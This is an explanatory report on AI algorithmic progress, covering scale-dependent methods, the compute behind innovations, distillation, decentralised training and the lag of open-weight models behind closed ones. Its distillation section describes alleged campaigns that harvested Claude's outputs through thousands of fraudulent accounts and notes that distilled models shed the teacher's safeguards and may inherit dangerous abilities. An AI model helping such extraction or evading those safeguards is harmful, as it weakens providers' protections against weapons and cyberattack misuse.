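| 10¹⁷ FLOP | half | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10 |
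| 10¹⁹ FLOP | a quarter | 10²¹ FLOP | 100 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | an eighth | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 |

B is the same method in every row. If developers switched from A to B one year and then only bought more chips each year, methods would appear to improve steadily to anyone measuring progress against A.

B's gain is proportional to C^(β/α − 1), where β is B's exponent and α is A's. The measured exponents give a power of about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. On the fitted curves, the advantage is roughly 15-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 37-fold at 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is about the most compute used in the experiments.

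Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, a better balance between model size and data accounts for a 3.7-fold gain, and all the other inventions together account for a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of the estimate they set out to explain. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

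At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions give only about a 20-fold gain. Moore's law would give about a 32-fold gain over ten years, so people training very small models may have gained more from better chips than from better methods.

The total is uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The abstract they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. Their largest Transformer took only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so they extrapolated to about 65,000 times as much compute, and their own results are a reason to distrust extrapolating that far. They also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have given LSTMs a better slope. The claim that most of the gain grew with scale is much more reliable,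 because it held under every change to the exponents that they tried.

Ho, whose estimate they were explaining, has largely accepted the point. He writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few scale-dependent changes rather than from finding many new ones.

### A mistake that small models hid

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to train a larger model and little of it to train on more text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 recommendation partly to the small size of the models in its experiments.

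Gundlach and colleagues' formula shows why the error was hard to see at small scale. Following Kaplan's advice wasted about 7% of the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 20% at 10²⁰, which a team could easily mistake for imperfect tuning. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a better balance of model size and training data was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute, and at 10²³ about 7 times as much.

A small team would have struggled to find this mistake. It also had little to gain from finding it, because the mistake was expensive only for developers with large budgets. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests that the correction took two years partly for this reason and partly because of the cost of the large training runs needed to reveal the problem.

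### Named methods at two model sizes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known methods into two classes. Compute-independent methods help about equally at low and high compute, while compute-dependent methods do little or even harm at low compute but help a lot at high compute. They first estimated each method's gain from published results, then tested five methods on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every model trained for 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the unmodified model took by the number the modified model needed to reach the same loss.

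| Method | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
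| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | independent | not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention skips most of those comparisons, and multi-query attention stores less information for each token. FlashAttention does the same calculation as standard attention but moves less data around in the chip's memory, so it saves time but not FLOP. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

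The experiments support the two classes less strongly than Sanderson and colleagues suggest. The dependent methods went from harmful to roughly neutral, and the independent ones helped at both sizes, but layer normalization and rotary encoding both became less useful in the larger model, and the combined gain fell by almost half. If that trend continued, methods in the "independent" class would be worth very little at the frontier. However, the two sizes differ by only a factor of about two, and none of the models finished training, so it would be rash to infer a trend in either direction.

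Two of the scores also look wrong. At 110 million parameters, sparse attention and multi-query attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model in the same number of steps. By the study's definition, their gains should be at least 1, but the reported figures are 0.96 and 0.93.

The classes are also imprecise. Multi-query attention mainly makes a finished model answer faster, which matters more as models grow but has little to do with training compute. The mixture-of-experts figure has a different problem, because the upper end of its range, 11-fold, comes from comparing the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3 with those of Meta's Llama 3.1, two models that differ in much more than their use of experts. Gundlach and colleagues settled on 2-fold for the same method.

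### How much compute the inventors used

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it takes to develop a new method, which neither of the studies above measured. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model of 2024. For each one, he added up the estimated compute for every model trained for the original publication, including comparison runs. He also recorded the speed of the hardware where he could.

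By this count, the paper that introduced the Transformer used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A current chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second could do the same computation in 28 hours and would cost about $56 to rent at $2 an hour. The Transformer is the most valuable scale-dependent improvement on record, and it was clearly not expensive to demonstrate, although the figure excludes Google's failed attempts.

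Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP. Most of them are ways to spread the same calculation over many chips, so nobody had to train a whole model to show that they work. But testing them can take a lot of hardware. Work on ZeRO, which divides the contents of memory among chips so that none stores everything, used the equivalent of about 50 of Nvidia's H100s.

The compute used for the remaining innovations grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper, so researchers were also spending more.

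Barnett then worked out that limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would limiting each project to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow the invention of new methods dramatically.

A small team faces both limits at once, and only around 14 of the 36 innovations fit within both if GPT-2's training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. More importantly, all eight innovations from 2024 exceed the GPT-2 limit. The one that needed the least compute, the fixed-step rule for balancing experts that Arcee later had to modify, took 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeek's version of the mixture-of-experts design took 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 14 months on eight H100s. Renting enough chips to do it faster would cost about $165,000, which is too much for most doctoral students but under 1% of what Arcee spent on its models.

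Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later checks that a method still helps in larger models, so they are minimums for the compute that researchers used. Researchers could have needed less than they used, since a team with little compute would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. Universities produced only seven of the 36 methods, but DeepSeek, a recent entrant, produced five of the 17 methods in V3. Barnett notes that DeepSeek's share may be inflated because developers tend to cite their own work.

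### Inventing a method and profiting from it

Newcomers with little compute may still matter even if the largest gains need scale. The Transformer took little compute to invent, and people could see that it worked in small models. Sanderson and colleagues argue that LSTMs are more efficient at small scale, citing research on speech. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs directly on text, the Transformer was well ahead even in models that were tiny by 2017 standards. A gain that grows with scale may therefore already be visible in small models.

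A small team can also test whether a method's advantage grows with scale by training it at several sizes, as Magic does, and comparing the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017. This approach would have revealed the Transformer's advantage, but probably not the error in Kaplan's advice, which hardly showed below 10²⁰ FLOP.

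A newcomer may invent a method that helps both it and a leader with more compute, but helps the leader more. Suppose the leader has 100 times the newcomer's compute and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Based on the measured exponents, the leader's advantage would grow from 100-fold to about 600-fold, measured by the compute LSTMs would need to match each one's results.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) considers what this means for anyone whose compute doesn't grow. In an earlier version of the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, methods had improved 21,400-fold by 2025 for developers who kept buying more compute. For someone held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the improvement was 155-fold, nearly all of it from the switch to Transformers. The difference may be larger, because two later studies found that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs also grows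 with scale, though their estimates of that gain differ. One put it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰.

Forethought also argues that more compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to find. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and the researcher would need little skill to notice. On this view, leaders have the first chance to discover methods that only stand out at high compute. Newcomers can discover them once they can afford that much compute, unless someone has already published them.

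Researchers disagree about how large the experiments have to be. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), who worked on the study with Sanderson, says that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the gains so far, and that this gives developers with large clusters a significant advantage in research. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI forecasting, objects that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that methods have kept improving even though few groups can afford frontier training runs. Josephson replies that leading developers' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects without a full run.

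The barrier in that reply affects academics more than well-funded start-ups. Renting a hundred H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $34,000 a week. Arcee used up to 512 chips just for its trial model, so a company of its size can work in the range that Josephson thinks is informative.

### How much is left to find

Byrnes puts more emphasis on how few large gains there have been. He thinks that the Transformer made a huge difference, and that all later improvements to the core design and training method have together added less than a 10-fold gain since 2018. If he is right, an outsider who tinkers with network designs can expect only a small gain. He acknowledges that he has never trained a language model and that he wrote the essay quickly. One commenter listed more than a dozen methods from DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and credited Muon alone with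 about a 2-fold gain. The Gundlach team replied that they had deliberately stopped at 2023.

As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open language model. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, which costs $73. Training OpenAI's original cost about $43,000, nearly 600 times as much. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6-fold, better core methods 5-fold, better use of the chips 2.5-fold and better training text 8-fold. He chose these rough figures to fit the total, but the largest factor in his estimate is training data, which the ablations did not test.

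Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small-scale experiment to separate the effects of better data from those of better model designs between 2019 and 2025. Taken at face value, it suggests that data work contributed most of the progress, but they call that reading naive. The result also may not hold for large models. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing poor text helps when compute is low, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, some data methods that look excellent in a student's experiment would be useless to a leading developer, though they would still help anyone building a small model.

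All three experimental studies leave out post-training, the instruction and reward training that follows pretraining, though it has become a large expense for developers such as Reflection AI. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale, because a model must succeed at some attempts before it can be rewarded for them, and small models reach a ceiling early. But it acknowledges that nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. Measuring this would be difficult because the result also depends on the data and on every earlier stage of training.

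Even if Forethought is right, the barrier may be lower here than in pretraining, because a team can test its idea on a capable open-weight model. The team still needs enough chips to run the model.

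## How know-how reaches newcomers

A newcomer to AI development gets most of its know-how from others. Arcee drew its design from published research, Moonshot adopted an optimizer from a public contest, and Reflection AI's founders had worked at Google DeepMind. A newcomer can also use the results of other developers' know-how without understanding it, by downloading trained weights or training on a stronger model's answers.

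### Papers, code and people

Newcomers can learn from papers and code which methods worked, but they learn little about the attempts that failed. Timing a reproduction is one way to gauge how much newcomers can do with papers and code. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. After DeepMind presented its results in late 2020, outsiders knew the general design but not the details. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and it published its paper on the same day as DeepMind. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold took half as much compute to train as AlphaFold 2.

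Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including its base model, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. The quick spread may be partly because rivals put more effort into repeating a breakthrough once they know it is possible. But the time between two releases is a poor measure of how long copying takes, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it and its rivals may already have been working on the same idea.

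Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that papers omit, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue an unstable training run. Nobody has measured how much know-how moves this way. Pay may indicate which companies attract the best people. According to Epoch, a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. Some researchers leave leading companies for smaller ones, for example OpenAI for the French developer Mistral AI, but others move in the opposite direction.

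Economists have studied these spillovers in other industries, and Epoch cites a finding that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when companies with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. The effect is modest, though market value is a very indirect measure of know-how.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models save newcomers far more work than papers do. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models for free, and Alibaba trained them on 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

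Companies that build on Qwen get the finished model without the training text or most of the code behind it, so they can't repeat Alibaba's pretraining or find out which parts of it mattered. They also depend on Alibaba to release the next version, and according to Epoch, Alibaba already keeps its best models closed.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a newcomer uses a stronger model, the teacher, to produce training examples for its own model, the student. It begins by collecting questions on the skills it wants, such as competition maths or repairing software. The teacher answers each question, ideally writing out its reasoning. The newcomer then throws away bad answers, which is easy when a program can check the result. Finally, it trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, exactly as in pretraining. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up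 of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training software minimises

loss = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's actual next token.

The word originally had a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces it to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. The loss then becomes

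loss = − Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) × log qₜ(v)

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and pₜ and qₜ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to it at position t. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "therefore" 30%. The student learns from both numbers, while a transcript contains only the word that the teacher happened to pick. Developers can do this with their own models or with open-weight ones, but customers of a closed model usually see only its text. Interconnects suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what they do with that text.

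The amount of copied text has grown enormously. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists well-known public collections of training examples. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average example therefore grew from roughly 190 tokens to more than 8,000, mainly because the later collection includes long passages of reasoning.

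### Copying style and copying reasoning

Early attempts at distillation looked better than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the best imitations as competitive with ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, the imitations did little better than the models they started from, except on tasks that the copied data covered well. They had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but were often wrong. Starting from a larger model helped much more than adding copied data, which made little difference. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of trying to imitate proprietary ones.

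Two years later, a much smaller dataset produced real gains. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues started with about 59,000 questions, mostly in maths and science, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Google's Gemini supplied the reasoning and the answers. The researchers then trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on these examples for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

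On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition for American high-school students, the model's score rose from 8 correct answers to 15. It reached 17 when the software added the word "Wait" each time the model would have stopped reasoning, which made it continue. Without the added reasoning, training on all 59,000 examples gave 16 correct answers, and training on 1,000 random ones gave 11. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than their number, though a difference of a few problems could easily be luck.

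DeepSeek worked on a larger scale. It trained several Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, which Epoch puts at around 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch collected the scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
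| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH is a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's. The largest student model came close to R1 in maths, though it has less than 5% of R1's 671 billion total parameters. The smaller students did worse, especially on the harder tests, so distillation can't transfer all of R1's ability to a very small model.

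DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher. That version solved 47% of the AIME problems, against 72.6% for the distilled one. For a company with a model of that size, copying R1's reasoning was cheaper and worked better than having the model discover its own. Epoch says in a note that the distilled models had access to R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on text generated by R1. Any outsider who could read R1's reasoning could therefore have trained a model the same way.

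Copied reasoning probably worked better than copied style because it contains more of what the student model needs to learn. A short answer gives the teacher model's conclusion but not how it got there, and a student that lacks the relevant fact can only learn to write something that sounds similar. A reasoning transcript shows the small steps, including checks and false starts. A good student can already do most of them, so it mainly has to learn to keep working and look for its own mistakes.

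The student model also has to be good before this training starts. The Qwen model that Muennighoff and colleagues used could already solve 84% of the MATH problems. A thousand worked examples are too few to teach a model mathematics, and even DeepSeek's 4 billion tokens are only about 0.02% of the text Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen. Gudibande's team started with much weaker models, the best of which was pretrained on about one trillion tokens. The later experiments changed both the student and the kind of data, so better students may account for much of the improvement.

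### The allegations of 2026

DeepSeek was entitled to distill its own model, but some companies have been accused of distilling other developers' models against the owners' terms. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of doing this with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. It said it had identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

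Earlier that month, OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a memo to a US House committee, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). None of the three companies Anthropic named had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba as well. In a letter to two US senators, it put the total at 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said that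 the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations were meant to hold China back.

Anthropic's next account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, was much longer and had larger numbers. It describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. Zhipu calls itself Z.ai outside China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
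|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages are better for comparison. Not every exchange produced a new training example, because some of the companies used Claude to grade or tidy up text they already had. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. The other two developers it names are MiniMax and SenseTime, Tian's former employer.

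Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for such accusations. On 30 September, Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

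The US government supports the companies' account. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and another Chinese developer, StepFun. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory describes distillation as the core of how these companies build models. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's development in AI, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

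This is official backing, but it's hard to say how independent it is. The AI companies hold the account records, so the agencies probably relied on the companies for at least part of the evidence. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. That evidence may not be independent either, because Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI.

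Outsiders can look for traces of the teacher model in the finished model. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. That fits the allegations, but the model could also have learned this from ordinary web pages, since many of them contain Claude's answers. Other researchers compare the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch says one such comparison could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but it isn't sure how strong this evidence is. Epoch has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

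At least one of the official claims looks doubtful. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities because the two releases were so close together (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence, and some praised K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's campaign targeted Anthropic's Opus models rather than Fable.

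It seems very likely that people working for several of these companies used Claude on a large scale without permission. Anthropic's figures are specific, and the companies have offered no detailed rebuttal. But it is hard to tell from account records how the companies used the answers, and harder still to tell how much the answers improved the finished models. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it supports the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. It argues that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed, because that progress depends significantly on distillation.

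Anthropic says that the safeguards that keep Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks do not carry over to a distilled model. For safety, this loss may matter more than what the student model does inherit. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could also help a student acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. If so, the teacher model's owner can't prevent this just by blocking dangerous questions, because general reasoning transfers too.

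A newcomer that wants to stay out of these disputes can train on the output of an open-weight model. The investment firm Sequoia Capital gives the example of the American start-up Thinking Machines, which pretrained its model Inkling independently, then used text from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage of training. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert expects this practice to grow because the best open models are now so strong. If the allegations against Moonshot are true, some of Claude's abilities may already have reached American start-ups this way, without the start-ups breaking any law.

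### How far know-how makes up for missing compute

Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and asks whether know-how can make up for the difference. A source of know-how narrows the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than it helps the leader. If both adopt a method that halves the compute they need, the gap is still more than tenfold.

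Inventing better methods does not look like a promising way for newcomers to catch up. Most of a developer's compute goes on experiments, so leaders, who have more compute, can run more of them. They can also pay more for researchers. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models and reasoning models, and neither was short of compute. Still, a shortage of chips pushes a company to economise, and Epoch credits DeepSeek with several clever inventions. Leaders may also be more reluctant to gamble on an untested method because a failed run costs them so much.

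Copying published methods is cheaper than inventing them, but leaders can copy too. Copying also takes time. A newcomer that understood a leader's new method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they still have to do most of the research despite being able to copy.

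Distillation is the most unequal of the three, because it mainly helps whoever is behind. Epoch's best guess is that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, but it says the evidence is poor. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch treats that factor of six as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI also distilled GPT-5-mini from a larger model. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

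Newcomers can copy enough text from leading models without much difficulty. Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its Qwen students. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens. But the s1 experiment suggests that thousands more examples of the same kind add little once the examples are good. A newcomer also still needs reinforcement learning to make its model reason reliably across many kinds of task, and leaders can keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers.

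Epoch concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier. If distillation is worth a factor of three, for example, a tenfold gap still only shrinks to just over threefold. This argument concerns matching a leader across the full range of skills. The savings can be far greater for one narrow skill, such as competition maths, and a newcomer might not need to close the rest of the gap to have a useful or dangerous product.

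### Training over the internet

Some newcomers hope to get around the shortage of compute by pooling other people's chips. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call this decentralised training if many contributors supply the chips and no central body is in charge. They use "distributed training" for one company coordinating several sites, as large companies do when they link their own data centres. No project was fully decentralised when they wrote, though some aimed to be.

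The main technical difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process different text and combine their corrections after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, this means sending about 20 gigabytes per step. That would take 160 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second, which adds up to six months of waiting over a run of 100,000 steps.

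Newer methods let each site train its own copy for many steps before it contacts the others. The sites then average what they have learned:

new weights = old weights + η × average of (site's weights − old weights)

where η sets how far the shared model moves. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods can reduce communication by as much as 500-fold. INTELLECT-1, a model by the start-up Prime Intellect, combined its copies only once every 38 minutes. Even on the slow connection in the example above, sending the weights would then take up only about 7% of the time.

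As of July 2025, the largest models that start-ups had pretrained this way had about 10 billion parameters, and they did worse on tests than other models of similar size. INTELLECT-1 trained on a trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × 10²² FLOP of compute. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 55 times as much, and Epoch guesses that o1 used more than 600 times as much. Kryś and colleagues note that these projects mainly aimed to show that the approach works, so later ones could do considerably better. They estimate that the leading start-ups in the field had raised around $145 million in total, about 3% of what Reflection AI alone has raised.

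There may be plenty of spare chips, since Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. But most home computers don't have enough memory for this kind of training. With standard settings, training takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 160 gigabytes for a 10-billion-parameter model, and each site has to hold a whole copy. Training over the internet also doesn't reduce the total compute a model needs, and the big companies can use any improvement in the method to link their own data centres. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect those companies to stay ahead. They see more promise in using scattered chips for the later stages of training, which need less communication. That would suit a newcomer that starts with an open-weight model.

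### AI systems as research engineers

AI models can also supply know-how directly, by doing work that a newcomer would otherwise have to hire experts to do. According to Anthropic's September report, for example, Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models and to work on new network designs, and SenseTime used it to write training software and monitor training runs.

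It is less clear how well AI systems can do research on their own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be overly critical of someone else's answer to their own question. Even so, the results suggest that a small team can now buy a good deal of engineering labour but still needs people who can judge whether an experiment is meaningful.

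Cheap engineering help from AI models may favour leaders more than newcomers. A leader can use its strongest model before anyone else and has the chips to run many more copies of it. Epoch judged in April 2026 that leaders' gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expects these gains to grow within a few years. If they do, leaders could pull further ahead even if the gap in compute stays the same.

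## Measurements of how far newcomers trail the leaders

Researchers usually measure how far newcomers are behind by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score on a test and an open-weight model reaching the same score.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1, released about 4.3 months later on 20 January 2025, beat several of o1-preview's benchmark scores.

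Those 4.3 months could describe the lag in January 2025 or in September 2024. The *backward-looking* lag, dated to January, is the age of the closed models that the best open model can match. The *forward-looking* lag, dated to September, is how long open developers will take to match the best closed model available at that time. The forward-looking lag is more useful to anyone preparing safeguards, but nobody can measure it for current closed models because open models have not yet matched them.

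Leaving out scores that no open model has matched yet would make the lag look too short. Suppose a closed model passes two benchmark scores in January. An open model matches one of them in April, and by October no open model has matched the other. The lag for the matched score is three months, but the average for both is already at least six. Published estimates of the current lag therefore mostly describe the past.

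### Epoch's estimates

Epoch AI bases most of its estimates on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

| What Epoch compared | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
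| Chinese and American models | since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models on furniture-assembly photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models in cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The three-month figure is approximate. Epoch AI estimated a lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It also counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2 counts as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126. For a while in 2024 there was no lag, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lag returned when OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September.

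Epoch AI calculated the four-month average lag by taking the best open model available on each day of the first five months of 2026 and finding the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The leading model did not count as significantly better if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns, which Epoch made by resampling the test results. This rule is generous to open models, and requiring them to score higher than the leading model raises the average lag to six months.

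Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how the choice of rule affects the measured lag. It scores 151.6, compared with 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. Under the stricter rule, K2.6 has not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag on that day is at least five months. Under the generous rule, a two-point difference may not count, so the lag can be shorter.

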